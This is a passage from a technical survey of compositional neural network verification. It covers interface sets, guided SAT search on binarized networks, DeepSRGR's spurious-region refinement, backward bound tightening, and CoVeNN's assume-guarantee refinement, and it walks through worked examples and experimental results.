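The same proof can start from N2. Solving Ver gives the harmful activation 110, and the solver checks whether Gen can produce it. Gen cannot, because no permitted x turns on both h1 and h2, so the core is "h1 = 1 and h2 = 1". Blocking this core in Ver also removes 111, which leaves no harmful activation. One round therefore produces the same interface set as before, now as a single clause.

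| | Starting from N1 | Starting from N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each proposal is | realizable, but perhaps harmless | harmful, but perhaps spurious |
| Checking a proposal takes | one run of N2 | a realizability check on N1 |
| Each core describes | activations that N2 handles correctly | activations that N1 cannot produce |
| The interface set | grows inside the safe set until it contains the reachable set | shrinks around the reachable set until it fits inside the safe set |

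Starting from N1 avoids spurious counterexamples but may require checking many harmless activations. It should work well when the permitted changes flip few bits at the cut, so that the reachable set is small. Starting from N2 should work well when few activations are harmful, or when a few facts about N1 exclude most of them. Chockler and colleagues likewise suggest swapping the two solvers when the second formula has fewer solutions.

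They also let the solvers exchange facts in both directions. In several cases, the first solver found shared variables with only one possible value, and adding those values to the second formula left it with no solutions. At a cut, these variables would be the bits that no permitted input can change.

Facts found during the search can also be reused in other proofs. A core found by starting from N1 depends on N2 and the set of acceptable outputs, but not on the input set, so a core found for one image of a 5 is valid for every other image of a 5. Starting from N2 gives facts about N1 and the input set, which remain valid if the property changes but not if the image does.

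### The 2018 experiment

Narodytska and colleagues tested networks with a first block of 200 neurons, three blocks of 100 neurons each, and an output block. They used MNIST handwritten digits, a version with rotated digits, and a version with photographs as the background. From each dataset they took 200 correctly classified images, 20 per digit, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 1, 3 or 5 intensity levels.

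They compared the guided search with a SAT solver on the whole formula and with integer linear programming (ILP), which expresses the network as linear constraints on whole numbers. Each case had a limit of 300 seconds. A case counted as solved if the method found a misclassified image or proved that there was none. The table gives the number of cases solved out of 200 and the mean time in seconds for those cases.

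| Dataset | Largest change | Plain SAT | ILP | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 (77.3) | 130 (31.5) | 171 (34.1) |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 (77.6) | 148 (29.0) | 181 (35.1) |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 (79.5) | 165 (29.1) | 188 (36.3) |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 (57.4) | 125 (10.9) | 197 (13.5) |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 (61.5) | 155 (9.3) | 198 (13.7) |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 (62.7) | 170 (11.3) | 198 (13.7) |
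| Background | 1 | 191 (18.3) | 143 (40.8) | 191 (12.8) |
| Background | 3 | 107 (43.8) | 67 (52.7) | 119 (44.6) |
| Background | 5 | 104 (48.8) | 70 (53.8) | 116 (47.4) |

Of the 1,800 cases, the guided search solved 1,559, plain SAT 1,528 and ILP 1,173. The lead over plain SAT is small, and on ordinary MNIST the guided search solved fewer cases than plain SAT at every size of change. One possible reason is that a solver slows down considerably when it is restricted to one part of the formula at a time, which Gurfinkel and Vizel describe as a general problem with such methods.

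The guided search has a lower mean time than plain SAT in eight of the nine rows. But the means cover different sets of images, since each method's mean leaves out the cases it failed to solve. This explains how ILP can have the lowest mean in some rows while solving the fewest cases.

For split proofs, the number of robustness proofs matters more than the number of solved cases, because finding a misclassified image does not require a complete interface set. Narodytska and colleagues report the number of proofs only for the background dataset. At a change of 1, the guided search and plain SAT each proved 138 images robust. At 3, the guided search proved 21 and plain SAT 20, and at 5 they proved 4 and 3. The guided search solved 12 more cases than plain SAT at both 3 and 5, but only one of the 12 was a proof each time. On this dataset, its advantage was almost entirely in finding misclassified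 images.

### What followed

Later progress came mainly from better handling of individual neurons. The 2018 formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses for a network with only 500 hidden neurons, because the encoding spelled out every counting condition in clauses. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) built MiniSatCS, a solver that works with the counts directly, which made it more than 100 times faster than an unmodified SAT solver. They also trained networks to be easier to verify. Verifiers for binarized networks had previously scaled even worse than those for real-valued ones, but with both changes, their system was 338 to 2,441 times faster than a leading exact verifier on real-valued networks of the same architecture.

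In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added proofs that a separate program can check. Of 125 benchmark queries in which the network was robust, 124 ended with a checked proof. Without proof generation, their solver finished each of the 960 benchmark queries within 75 seconds, while MiniSatCS needed up to 309 seconds. Both solvers work on the whole network, and neither team compared its solver with the guided search, so it is unclear whether splitting would still help once the solver handles counts directly.

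Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, work layer by layer from the permitted inputs, keeping a set at each layer that contains every reachable combination of bits. From this set they derive constraints on the next layer, the simplest of which fixes a bit that no permitted input can change. Finding each constraint requires solving an integer program for one layer, which is much easier than solving the full problem. Like a search that starts from N2, this method derives facts about N1, but it tests a list of natural candidates instead of responding to hidden counterexamples. Within the same time limits, their techniques could verify networks against larger input changes than earlier integer programming methods.

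### Why binary activations guarantee an end

Each round of the guided search blocks at least the activation it has just tested, and Gen never proposes a blocked activation again. The number of rounds therefore cannot exceed the number of reachable activations, which is at most 2^m for m bits at the cut. For the 200 neurons in the first block, 2^200 is about 1.6 × 10^60, so in practice the number of rounds depends on how many activations each core blocks. A core of k bits blocks 2^(200−k) activations, reachable or not.

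This argument fails with real values, as a small change to the running example shows. Let h1 = ReLU(x + 1) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x), with x between −1 and 1 as before, and require y = h1 + h2 to be at most 2.5. The output is always 2, so the property is true. If Gen proposes x = 0, the activation is (1, 1), and the core is "h1 = 1 and h2 = 1". Blocking this core excludes only x = 0, so the search could go on forever, as it could when refinement removed single activations from the square.

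Linear constraints also help here. In the interpolation method for linear arithmetic that Rümmer describes, a solver finds non-negative multipliers for the inequalities of A and B that make their weighted sum a contradiction. The part of the sum that comes from A is an interpolant. Here A contains h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 1, and B contains h1 + h2 > 2.5. Adding the two inequalities from A gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which holds for every reachable activation and contradicts B, so one round completes the proof.

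However, the choice of interpolant can affect whether the search finishes. In the original running example, with the limit at 1.5, the proposal x = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0), and the same method gives only h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5. The next proposal can be x = 0.51, and the search can continue in ever smaller steps without finishing. Negating B's inequality gives a weaker interpolant, h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5, which covers the whole reachable set at once.

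### Interpolants for real-valued networks

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) use interpolants of this kind to explain a network's decisions. They start from one input and its class, and compute an interpolant between that input and the statement that the network gives some other class. The interpolant defines a region around the input in which the class cannot change. Unlike a box, this region can express relations between features, such as age and cholesterol in a model of heart-attack risk.

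Each region takes a single call to the solver. This took about 0.04 seconds on average for the heart-attack model, which has 50 hidden neurons, and about 10 seconds for a digit classifier with 200. Weak and strong interpolants differed greatly here too. The algorithm for the strongest interpolants never extended the region beyond the original input. The algorithm for the weakest interpolants produced formulas with about 67,000 constraints on average for the digit classifier, compared with 209 for the three algorithms in between.

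Shrinking the formulas was slow. On the heart-attack model, removing every unnecessary constraint reduced one kind of interpolant from 51 constraints to about 4, but the average time rose to 17 seconds. On the two larger models, this reduction exceeded the two-hour limit for a dataset.

The method uses the same logic as the 2018 search, which also extends one harmless point to a region. Since N2 is a network whose inputs are the activations at the cut, the method could in principle be applied there. Labbaf and colleagues used it only on input features and for one sample at a time. An interface set would need enough of these regions to cover every reachable activation, which is harder than explaining a single decision.

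## Tightening hidden-layer bounds with the negated property

An interface set must contain every reachable activation. A proof by contradiction can work with much less, because it assumes that some permitted input violates the property and only has to follow what that input could do. Several verifiers use this assumption to tighten their bounds on hidden neurons:

1. Relax the network to linear constraints, as in an ordinary proof.
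2. Add the negated property as a further constraint.
3. Recompute the lower and upper bounds of the hidden neurons under all these constraints.

If the constraints have no solution, the property is true, since any real violation would satisfy them. If they have a solution, the bounds may still shrink. Tighter bounds give a tighter relaxation, so repeating the steps can shrink the bounds further.

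### Why the new bounds are not an interface set

In the running example, a violation requires h1 + h2 to exceed 1.5. On the unit square, neither activation can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.5. Each neuron's bounds therefore shrink from [0, 1] to [0.5, 1].

The smaller box contains every harmful activation in the square but no reachable ones, because every input leaves one of the neurons at zero. Using it as an interface set would be unsound. Since y is at least 1 on this box, a tool that doesn't track where the bounds came from could "prove" that the network's output is always at least 1, even though the input 0 gives an output of 0.

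There is a sound way to use such a box at a cut. Let I be an interface set that contains the reachable set, and let J be any set that contains all the hidden counterexamples in I. Then:

> If no x in X has N1(x) in J, then N(x) lies in Y for every x in X.

Any input that violated the property would produce a hidden counterexample in J. This is the region check with J as the region. Unlike the exact set of bad activations, J can be a plain box, so the solver for N1 needs no description of N2.

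In the running example, the relaxation h1 ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2 leaves x = 0 as the only possible input for this J. Recomputing the bounds at that input gives h1 = 0, which contradicts h1 ≥ 0.5 and completes the proof.

The same argument overcomes the convex-hull limit. When N2 computes the smaller of the two activations and the output bound is 0.25, a violation can occur only if both activations are at least 0.25. The first round narrows x to between −0.5 and 0.5, the second leaves only x = 0, and the third rules that out. This works because J, unlike a convex interface set, doesn't have to contain (1, 0), (0, 1) or their midpoint.

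The box loses information, however. Suppose the limit on h1 + h2 is 1.01. A linear program that includes both halves of the network rules out a violation immediately, because the linear upper bounds on h1 and h2 add up to 1. The box only requires each activation to be at least 0.01, which narrows x to between −0.98 and 0.98. Passing the new upper bounds back to N2 raises both lower bounds to 0.03, and the range of x narrows to ±0.92, then ±0.74, then ±0.2. h1 + h2 is then at most 0.4, so the proof ends after four passes through N1.

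These split proofs follow from the definitions. The tools that use the negated property in practice keep the network whole.

### How DeepSRGR rules out a region

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, built a tool called DeepSRGR to prove the robustness of classifiers. It starts from DeepPoly, an incomplete method that bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier ones. The refinement then runs as follows:

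1. Run DeepPoly and list the wrong classes that it cannot exclude.
2. Choose one of these classes and add the constraint that its score is at least the correct class's score. The solutions form a potential spurious region.
3. If a linear programming solver finds the region empty, move on to the next class.
4. Otherwise, minimise and maximise every input and every undecided ReLU over the region. Some of the ReLUs turn out to be always on or always off there.
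5. Run DeepPoly again with the new bounds and return to step 3, for at most five rounds.

DeepSRGR reports the image as robust if it rules out every wrong class, and returns "unknown" otherwise. It returns to the original bounds for each new class because the refined bounds assume that a particular class wins. It can still reuse the fact that a ruled-out class never beats the correct one, since that holds for all permitted inputs.

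The paper's example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

- y1 = ReLU(z1), with z1 = x1 − x2
- y2 = ReLU(z2), with z2 = x1 + x2 + 2.5

The property is that y2 is greater than y1. The second neuron is always on, since z2 is at least 0.5. The first is undecided, with z1 between −2 and 2, and DeepPoly uses the upper bound y1 ≤ z1/2 + 1. Substituting this gives

y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1.5

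The right-hand side is −0.5 at (−1, −1), so the proof fails. The real difference at that input is 0.5.

Now assume a violation, y2 ≤ y1. Together with the inequality above, this requires x1 + 3x2 ≤ −3, which leaves a small triangle of inputs in one corner of the square. Linear programming over this region gives new bounds:

| Variable | Before | If the property is violated |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
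| x2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to −2/3 |
| z1 | −2 to 2 | −1/3 to 1 |

With the narrower range for z1, DeepPoly's upper bound becomes y1 ≤ 0.75z1 + 0.25, and

y2 − y1 ≥ 0.25x1 + 1.75x2 + 2.25

The lower bound has risen from −0.5 to 0.25, so any violating input would have y2 greater than y1. This contradicts the definition of a violation, so no violating input exists. The bound z1 ≤ 1 does not hold for the whole network, since the input (1, −1) gives z1 = 2. This proof can ignore that input because its outputs, y1 = 2 and y2 = 2.5, do not violate the property, but an interface set must account for it.

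### Why a region and not a counterexample

Yang and colleagues say their method differs fundamentally from counterexample-guided refinement because constraints guide it rather than a concrete counterexample. They found a concrete counterexample challenging to construct in their setting. A linear programming solver can easily return some point of the region, so the difficulty is presumably finding an informative one. In the example, the solver might return the input (−1, −1) with y1 = 1 and y2 = 0.5. Running the network on that input shows that y1 is actually 0, but this clears only that input, not the rest of the triangle. Bounds over the region apply to every possible violation at once.

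The method is sound because the constraints still admit every real violation of the kind under consideration after each round. The implementation does not strictly guarantee soundness because it ignores floating-point error. Sound linear programming was too slow for the experiments.

More rounds do not always help, because a narrower range can make DeepPoly's relaxation worse in places. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from −2 to 3, DeepPoly uses z as the lower bound, but for the range −2 to 1 it uses 0. At z = 1, the narrower range allows an output of 0, which the wider one excluded. DeepSRGR avoids this particular loss by using both lower bounds in its linear programs.

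### Results on digits and aircraft advisories

Yang and colleagues trained seven MNIST digit classifiers, ranging from 6 layers of 20 neurons to 6 layers of 500, to compare DeepPoly with DeepSRGR, which adds the refinement. For three images per network, they searched for the largest change per pixel, or radius, that each tool could prove harmless. DeepSRGR's radii were about 10 to 38 percent larger than DeepPoly's. The gains were smallest on the deepest network, with 9 layers of 200 neurons, where the radii rose from 0.021, 0.010 and 0.017 to 0.023, 0.011 and 0.019.

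They also fixed a difficult radius for four of the networks and tried 50 images on each:

| Network | Radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR, average time | DeepSRGR, longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s | 3,384 s |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s | 7,508 s |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s | 23,157 s |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s | 61,760 s |

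Kotha and colleagues, apparently working from the version published in 2021, list 31 proofs instead of 25 for the 6 × 200 network.

The long times come from the number of linear programs. One image on the 9 × 200 network had 987 undecided neurons. Together with the 784 pixels, these required about 3,500 linear programs, two for each neuron or pixel, in the first round for a single wrong class. Raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 on the 15 failed images of the smallest network produced only two more proofs, and raising it to 50 produced no others.

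The ACAS Xu experiment addressed the weaker question of what share of the permitted inputs could violate the property. Conditional bounds suit this question well because the box of inputs left over for a wrong class contains every input that could receive that class. In the two-neuron example, the box after the first round covers a twelfth of the square, so at least 91 percent of the inputs are already proved safe before DeepPoly runs again.

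The test used five inputs on three networks, with radii 0.02 to 0.06 beyond what DeepPoly could prove. Each input region was split into 32 parts. In more than 90 percent of cases, DeepSRGR's upper limit on the unsafe share was at most half of DeepPoly's, and in more than 75 percent it was under a tenth. The paper gives no running times for these tests, and the results do not show how often DeepSRGR could prove ordinary robustness on ACAS Xu.

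### Working backwards one layer at a time

Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, studied Decima, a graph neural network that decides which job a computing cluster should run next. Written out as an ordinary network, Decima has 140 layers, counting weighted sums and activation functions separately. They needed tighter bounds because the errors of a forward relaxation can grow exponentially with depth.

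Their method alternates between a forward and a backward pass. The forward pass uses DeepPoly to bound each layer from the inputs. The backward pass starts from the forbidden outputs and moves towards the input, solving two linear programs for each neuron, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. Each program includes the relaxed constraints of all later layers, their forward bounds and the negated property. The next forward pass starts from both sets of bounds.

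If the two passes compute non-overlapping ranges for a neuron, the property is true. In the paper's small example, a violation would need one early neuron to be at or below −1.5, but the forward pass shows it never falls below −0.1. If no contradiction appears, the passes repeat until a round fixes no more neurons as on or off, usually within six rounds. An exact solver can then take over, using the refined bounds to narrow its search.

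The linear programs for neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other's results, so they can run in parallel. Wu and colleagues note that refining only selected neurons would reduce the computation, but they refined all of them in their tests.

The main property was that users cannot get a job scheduled sooner by exaggerating its size. The table also includes two MNIST classifiers with a radius of 0.02. "Bounds only" means that no exact solver took over.

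| Test | Queries | Forward pass only | One backward pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 jobs, exact solver | 66 | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| 10 jobs, exact solver | 232 | 207 | 224 | 226 |
| 5 jobs, bounds only | 66 | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| 10 jobs, bounds only | 232 | 0 | 83 | 94 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100, bounds only | 100 | 31 | 52 | 56 |
| MNIST, 8 × 100, bounds only | 100 | 24 | 43 | 46 |

Users could exaggerate twentyfold in the rows with the exact solver but only eightfold in the rows without it, so the two sets of rows are not directly comparable. Within each row, nearly all of the gain comes from the first backward pass. Repeating the passes on the 10-job queries with the exact solver solved two more queries and raised the average time from 206 to 324 seconds.

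### What is missing for a split proof

Both methods keep the constraints that link one layer to another. DeepSRGR's linear programs cover the whole network. Those of Wu and colleagues cover everything from the current layer to the output, which is almost the whole network when that layer is near the input. These constraints make the bounds more precise, as the example with the limit of 1.01 showed, but memory use still grows with depth. Neither paper reports how much memory the linear programs took. DeepSRGR ran on a server with 512 GB, and each scheduler query had 128 GB, compared with the 24 GB graphics card on which whole-network verifiers failed in the CoVeNN experiments.

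The backward pass would be easy to split. When it reaches the cut, its linear programs contain only N2 and the bounds at the cut. A tool could save the resulting box as J, discard N2 and continue with N1 alone. It would also make sense to refine only selected neurons, most obviously those at the cut. None of these papers tests such a version, so the loss of precision on a realistic network is unknown. This version would differ from CoVeNN's interval refinement, whose bounds must hold for every permitted input.

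### Output constraints in current verifiers

Later work has mostly replaced the linear programming solver. *ARENA* (Zhong, 2023) still follows DeepSRGR closely and reports significantly better precision. It relaxes several ReLUs jointly and can eliminate several spurious regions at once.

Kotha and colleagues designed INVPROP to bound preimages, but it can also add the negated property to an ordinary robustness proof. They added INVPROP to αβ-CROWN and reran DeepSRGR's four MNIST tests. The combination proved 45, 39, 30 and 40 images robust, with average times between 1.0 and 8.7 seconds. αβ-CROWN alone proved 45, 38, 29 and 37, so most of the progress came from αβ-CROWN rather than INVPROP.

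On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, αβ-CROWN alone proved 48 of 116 difficult queries, and using the negated property proved 6 more. To limit computation, the runs with the negated property tightened only the last two hidden layers. Applying output constraints only to N2 would be a similar compromise.

Zhou and colleagues use the negated property with almost no extra computation when they divide the inputs into smaller regions, because the verifier has already computed a linear lower bound on the output for each region. The property holds wherever that bound is positive, so only the remaining inputs need more work. In DeepSRGR's two-neuron example, these are the inputs with x1 + 3x2 ≤ −3. A simple formula gives the smallest box around them, and recomputing the bounds on z1 over that box gives −1/3 to 1, the same bounds that DeepSRGR obtained from linear programs.

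They can also apply the constraints directly to hidden neurons, selecting those likely to matter most when there are too many. The table gives subproblems and total time on three competition benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Neither method | Smaller input box | Hidden bounds as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| lsnc (controllers) | 142 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.33 million, 84 s |
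| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Tightening the hidden bounds always reduced the number of subproblems, but on two of the three benchmarks it took longer than shrinking the box alone. It saved time on harder problems. For the larger of two quadrotor controllers, verification with tightened bounds finished in about 29 hours, while the other two configurations reached the three-day limit.

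*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses zonotopes, sets in which every point is a weighted sum of shared factors between −1 and 1. The inputs and outputs depend on the same factors, and the outputs also depend on extra factors for the relaxation error. A condition for an unsafe output is therefore a linear condition on the factors. Giving the error factors their most permissive values turns this into a condition on the input, which in the two-neuron example is again x1 + 3x2 ≤ −3. These steps use only matrix operations, and the tests ran on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

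The refinement cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on ACAS Xu and from 4,402 to 1,529 on a set of sentence classifiers. The share of queries solved rose from 80.8 to 89.2 percent on the sentence classifiers and stayed at 99.5 percent on ACAS Xu. The slowest step on ACAS Xu took 303 milliseconds instead of 119, but the longest query finished in less than half the time. The method is part of CORA. Koller and colleagues state that the refined set contains all the unsafe inputs, but its image need not contain all the outputs.

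## Refining interval assumptions without counterexamples in CoVeNN

The bounds that CoVeNN tightens hold for every permitted input, unlike bounds that assume a violation, so each of its boxes is a valid interval interface. CoVeNN has also handled networks with up to 110 layers, much larger than those in earlier split proofs.

CoVeNN, described in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, takes a network, a property, an existing verifier and three settings: the number of neurons to tighten per round (P), a factor between 0 and 1 (F), and the maximum number of rounds (r). None of its steps uses a hidden-layer counterexample.

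### Choosing the cuts

CoVeNN treats the network as a graph of computations and cuts it into K sub-networks, N1 to NK. It chooses K and the cuts automatically, using four preferences:

- Cut at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers handle the resulting sub-networks well.
- Cut where few values cross, so that the interface set has few dimensions.
- Cut late, which Duong and colleagues say makes the interface set less imprecise.
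- Make each sub-network as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are few of them.

The second preference matters for residual networks. Each residual block has a main path and a shortcut around it. A cut inside a block requires describing the values on both paths, while a cut between two blocks requires describing only one set of values.

These preferences can conflict. For example, the narrowest layer may come early. The paper gives no rule for weighing one preference against another, and lists adaptive choices of this kind as future work.

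### The coarse boxes

CoVeNN first uses the verifier to compute lower and upper bounds on the outputs of N1 over the permitted inputs X. These bounds form a box, which becomes the input set of N2. The bounds on N2's outputs form the next box, and so on to the end of the network. If the last box contains only acceptable outputs, CoVeNN has proved the property and stops.

Each box discards the relations between neurons, and according to Duong and colleagues, the first boxes are too coarse to prove most properties.

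### Proposing tighter bounds

Each round of refinement visits the sub-networks before the last one in order, and does the following at each:

1. Use gradients to search the sub-network's input set for inputs that make each output neuron as low as possible, then search again for inputs that make it as high as possible. The extremes found are L_sample and U_sample.
2. Compute an interval between these extremes and the coarse bounds, L_over and U_over.
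3. Select the P neurons for which this interval is widest.
4. Ask the verifier to prove the new lower and upper bounds for those neurons.
5. Replace each old bound with the one the verifier established.

CoVeNN ends the round by trying to verify NK on the box at the last cut. If this succeeds, the proof is complete. Otherwise, CoVeNN starts another round, or returns "unknown" if it has reached the limit on rounds or time.

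The interval in step 2 comes from two formulas:

L_int = L_sample − F · (L_sample − L_over)

U_int = U_sample + F · (U_over − U_sample)

The proposal is the sampled interval when F = 0 and the coarse interval when F = 1. The sampled interval would be a poor proposal because a gradient search can easily miss the true extremes, and a value just outside the interval would then refute it.

For N1, every sampled value comes from a permitted input, so no valid interval can be narrower than the sampled one. Searches in later sub-networks, however, start from the previous box, which may contain unreachable activations, so a neuron's true range can be narrower than its sampled range. The boxes at earlier cuts therefore limit how far CoVeNN can tighten the later ones.

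### Using a proof that fails

Suppose CoVeNN proposes that a neuron's value Y is at least b. The verifier computes a lower bound l on Y − b. If l is zero or more, the proposal holds. If l is negative, the proof has failed, but the verifier has still established that

Y ≥ b + l

and CoVeNN adopts b + l as the new lower bound. For a proposed upper bound Y ≤ b, the verifier computes a lower bound l on b − Y, and the new upper bound is b − l.

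Take a neuron with coarse bounds −5 and 5 and sampled extremes −2 and 2, and let F be 1/2. The proposal is

L_int = −2 − ½ · (−2 + 5) = −3.5

U_int = 2 + ½ · (5 − 2) = 3.5

Suppose the verifier can prove only that Y + 3.5 ≥ −0.5 and 3.5 − Y ≥ −0.5. CoVeNN then loosens each proposed bound by 0.5, to −4 and 4. The interval still shrinks from a width of 10 to 8, although neither proposed bound was proved. With the same sampled extremes, the next round would propose −3 and 3.

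### The paper's example, recomputed

These numbers describe the first of two hidden neurons in the paper's own example. That network has inputs x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1, and the property is y1 > y2. The paper gives the interpolated box as ±3 and ±5, with a factor of 0.5. The formulas give something else:

| Box | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
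| Sampled | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| Interpolated, as printed | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 |
| Interpolated with F = 1/2 | −3.5 to 3.5 | −7 to 7 |
| Interpolated with F = 1/3 | −3 to 3 | −6 to 6 |
| After loosening, as printed | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 |

The printed box needs F = 1/3 for the first neuron and F = 1/6 for the second, so no single factor produces it. This error doesn't affect the proof's validity, because the interpolated box is only a guess. If the verifier can establish ±4 and ±7, then with F = 1/2 the second neuron's proposed bounds hold and only the first neuron's need loosening.

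The conference slides for *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* use the same boxes. They mark the proof about the second sub-network as failing on ±3 and ±5 but succeeding on ±4 and ±7, even though a proof that holds for a box also holds for any smaller box inside it. The failure marks probably mean only that ±3 and ±5 were unusable because the proof about the first sub-network had failed on them.

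Because of the loosening step, the choice of F should matter little. The sum b + l is the verifier's lower bound on Y, and b would cancel out if the verifier always computed the best bound it could. In practice, verifiers tend to stop once they have proved the requested property, so F mostly determines how much computation they do. A small F sets a tight target and may take a lot of time, while a large F lets the verifier stop early with a looser bound.

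### Why the result is sound

The argument is the composition rule applied K − 1 times, plus one step for the refinement. Initially, each box contains everything its sub-network can produce from the box before it. Refinement replaces some bounds with ones the verifier has proved over the current input box. The other bounds remain valid when the earlier boxes shrink, because a smaller input set cannot produce new outputs. Every box therefore still contains the reachable set at its cut, so a proof about NK on the last box covers every input in X.

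All of this assumes that the verifier is sound. Duong and colleagues prove the loosening step for failed proposals, where l is negative, but the algebra is the same when l is positive, and the new bound is then tighter than the proposal.

The printed algorithm overwrites the old bound with the new one without comparing them, so a verifier that returns a loose bound on a query could widen an interval. The wider interval would still be sound, but keeping the tighter of the two bounds would be better, since it is also sound and never widens the interval.

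CoVeNN always terminates because the number of rounds is limited. It is incomplete, since proving a true property may take more rounds, a better verifier, or an interface set that is not a box.

### The test networks

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 20 randomly generated properties per network. Four of the networks are residual image classifiers with 6, 12, 18 and 36 blocks. Their properties require the predicted class to stay the same when an image changes slightly.

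The other three are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. Their properties require every pixel of the reconstruction to stay within a fixed distance β of the original image when the input changes slightly. Their architecture is a simplified version of the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The narrow layer that holds the code is a natural place to cut the network, since all the information has to pass through it.

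Each attempt was limited to a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 3,600 seconds and four rounds of refinement. The table shows how many of the 20 properties each tool proved. CoVeNN uses NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier in the third and fourth results columns, and αβ-CROWN in the last.

| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | αβ-CROWN alone | CoVeNN, no refinement | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | CoVeNN with αβ-CROWN |
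|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 20 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 4 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| All | | 14 | 11 | 45 | 95 | 59 |

### Where the extra proofs came from

Splitting without refinement raised the total number of proofs from 14 to 45. All 31 extra proofs were on the three deepest ResNets, where neither verifier could prove anything alone. For those properties, the coarse boxes were already good enough, and insufficient memory had been the only obstacle.

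Refinement then added 50 proofs, 41 on the autoencoders and nine on ResNet18, where it doubled the number of proofs. It added none on ResNet12 or ResNet36. ResNet6 did not test refinement, because CoVeNN did not split that network and so had no interface set to refine.

The published abstract of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* reports that CoVeNN verified nearly seven times more problems than leading verifiers. That ratio depends as much on the choice of networks as on the method, since the team deliberately looked for problems that existing tools couldn't handle. Adding another 100-layer network would have raised it further. When whole-network verification fits in memory, CoVeNN usually has no advantage. In the team's separate test of networks with 3, 6 and 9 blocks, it proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT.

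Running verifiers on the CPU did not get around the GPU's memory limit. Duong and colleagues reran NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN on a CPU with 128 GB of RAM for problems that had exhausted the GPU's memory. Either the operating system killed the run or a single pass to compute bounds took more than 30 minutes. Two verifiers designed for CPUs, nnenum and Marabou, solved none of the 140 problems.

The choice of underlying verifier mattered a lot for the autoencoders but little for the ResNets, where CoVeNN proved 51 properties with NeuralSAT and 49 with αβ-CROWN. The team found that several of αβ-CROWN's optimizations do not support transposed convolutions, the layers that enlarge the image again during reconstruction. They also did not tune αβ-CROWN's many settings as its developers do for competitions. The gap on the autoencoders therefore probably reflects the state of αβ-CROWN in 2025.

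### How much the bounds tightened

Duong and colleagues recorded what refinement did on every problem for which CoVeNN split the network. The averages were:

| Network | Neurons tightened | Reduction in their ranges | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, base | 90.6% | 31.2% | 2.1 |
| VAE, wide | 80.7% | 21.0% | 1.9 |
| VAE, deep | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.2 |
| ResNet12 | 18.6% | 5.9% | 0.6 |
| ResNet18 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.6 |
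| ResNet36 | 1.1% | 5.8% | 0.5 |

On the base and wide autoencoders, refinement worked as intended. It narrowed the intervals of most neurons at the cut by a fifth to a third, and the number of proofs rose from 3 to 39 out of 40.

On the deep autoencoder, 15 of the 20 problems timed out during the refinement rounds. Few neurons had tighter intervals by then.

The ResNets had far fewer rounds. ResNet12 averaged 0.6 over 20 properties, or about 12 rounds in total. Nine properties needed none, so the 11 that CoVeNN failed to prove had roughly one each. ResNet36 had about 10 rounds over seven failures, or about 1.4 each. Both averages are well below the limit of four, so the hour had presumably run out. Duong and colleagues conclude that further refinement does not help on these two networks, but it would be fairer to conclude that it was barely tested.

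One likely reason for the small percentages is that P is fixed. ResNet36 has about 1,032,000 neurons in 110 layers, or roughly 9,400 per layer, so a round that tightens 128 neurons covers little more than 1 percent of an average layer. The autoencoders' layers are much narrower. This doesn't explain the deep autoencoder, though, because its layers are even narrower on average.

The ResNet18 result is harder to explain. Eleven of the network's properties went through refinement, with about one round each. Even if the averages in the table include the other nine, refinement narrowed only about a tenth of the neurons by about a tenth of their range. That alone could have doubled the number of proofs, but it would be surprising.

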